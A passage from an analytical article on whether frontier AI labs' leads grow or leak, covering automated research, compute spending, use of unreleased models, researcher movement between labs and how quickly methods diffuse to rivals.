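A leader could still gain more if its models become good at choosing what to work on, which researchers now mostly do themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in an Anthropic experiment, Claude matched researchers' judgement about the next step at difficult points in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

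### Compute and unreleased models

Computing power is the easiest input to compare. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's rises by a third each year. That would widen Anthropic's lead if it already spends more, and otherwise help it catch up.

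Research agents add to a lab's need for money. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of them a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that total use was growing fast enough to quadruple in two months. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. A poorer lab with an equally good model could not afford to use it on this scale.

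The reinvestment loop has not produced a runaway lead over Chinese developers, though. Epoch AI puts the revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, yet the best Chinese open-weight models have stayed only months behind.

Mink, writing in the newsletter The Rundown, argues that labs gain a further advantage by using their strongest models before anyone else can. Rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot access, so keeping it private lowers d as well as raising f. It also makes the lead hard to see. If two labs release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model three months earlier and the other only one month earlier, the first lab has a two-month lead that the release dates don't show. But Mink points out that OpenAI's report has no controlled comparison with its competitors, so it cannot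 establish the size of the advantage.

OpenAI's summer of 2026 is an example of both the advantage and its limits, since a lab cannot get the full benefit of an unreleased model that it does not trust enough to use freely. OpenAI was running training experiments on its Astra models by 20 July, more than six weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra. But the training pause after the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks, and from 7 August OpenAI allowed work on Astra only in more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent, though researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving capacity to other models.

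### How a lead leaks

People carry ideas from one lab to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later for Thinking Machines, a new lab. California law voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Departing researchers are not allowed to take code or model parameters with them, but they know which experiments worked and which didn't. Movement between labs can also widen a lead if the best people all go to the leader.

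Methods used to spread faster because labs published them. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its business on it. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding even the size of GPT-4. But secrecy did not hold rivals back for long. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several mathematics and programming tests, and described how it had trained the model. OpenAI had o1 for some time before the preview, so the true gap was longer than four months. But rivals could see from the preview that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's paper then gave other labs a method to follow.

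At Sytsma's fastest rate for closing the technology gap, the gap would take more than two years to halve. The range of rates is based partly on studies of how quickly ordinary research investment loses value, typically about 15 percent a year. AI labs have often matched a rival's new ability within months, sometimes by distillation, so d is probably far higher than those studies suggest. It is hard to measure separately because the lag that outsiders observe reflects both feedback and diffusion.

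Automated research could raise d too. Once a rival knows that a method works, reproducing it is a well-defined task with an easily checked result, and agents are better at such tasks than at deciding what to study. Even if a leader hides the method, selling the model shows rivals what performance they can try to match.

Comparable figures from several labs would make it easier to tell which force is stronger. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators check its numbers from inside the company. It also warns that the numbers would shift if the labs agreed to slow down together, so a change in f might then reflect the agreement more than the technology.
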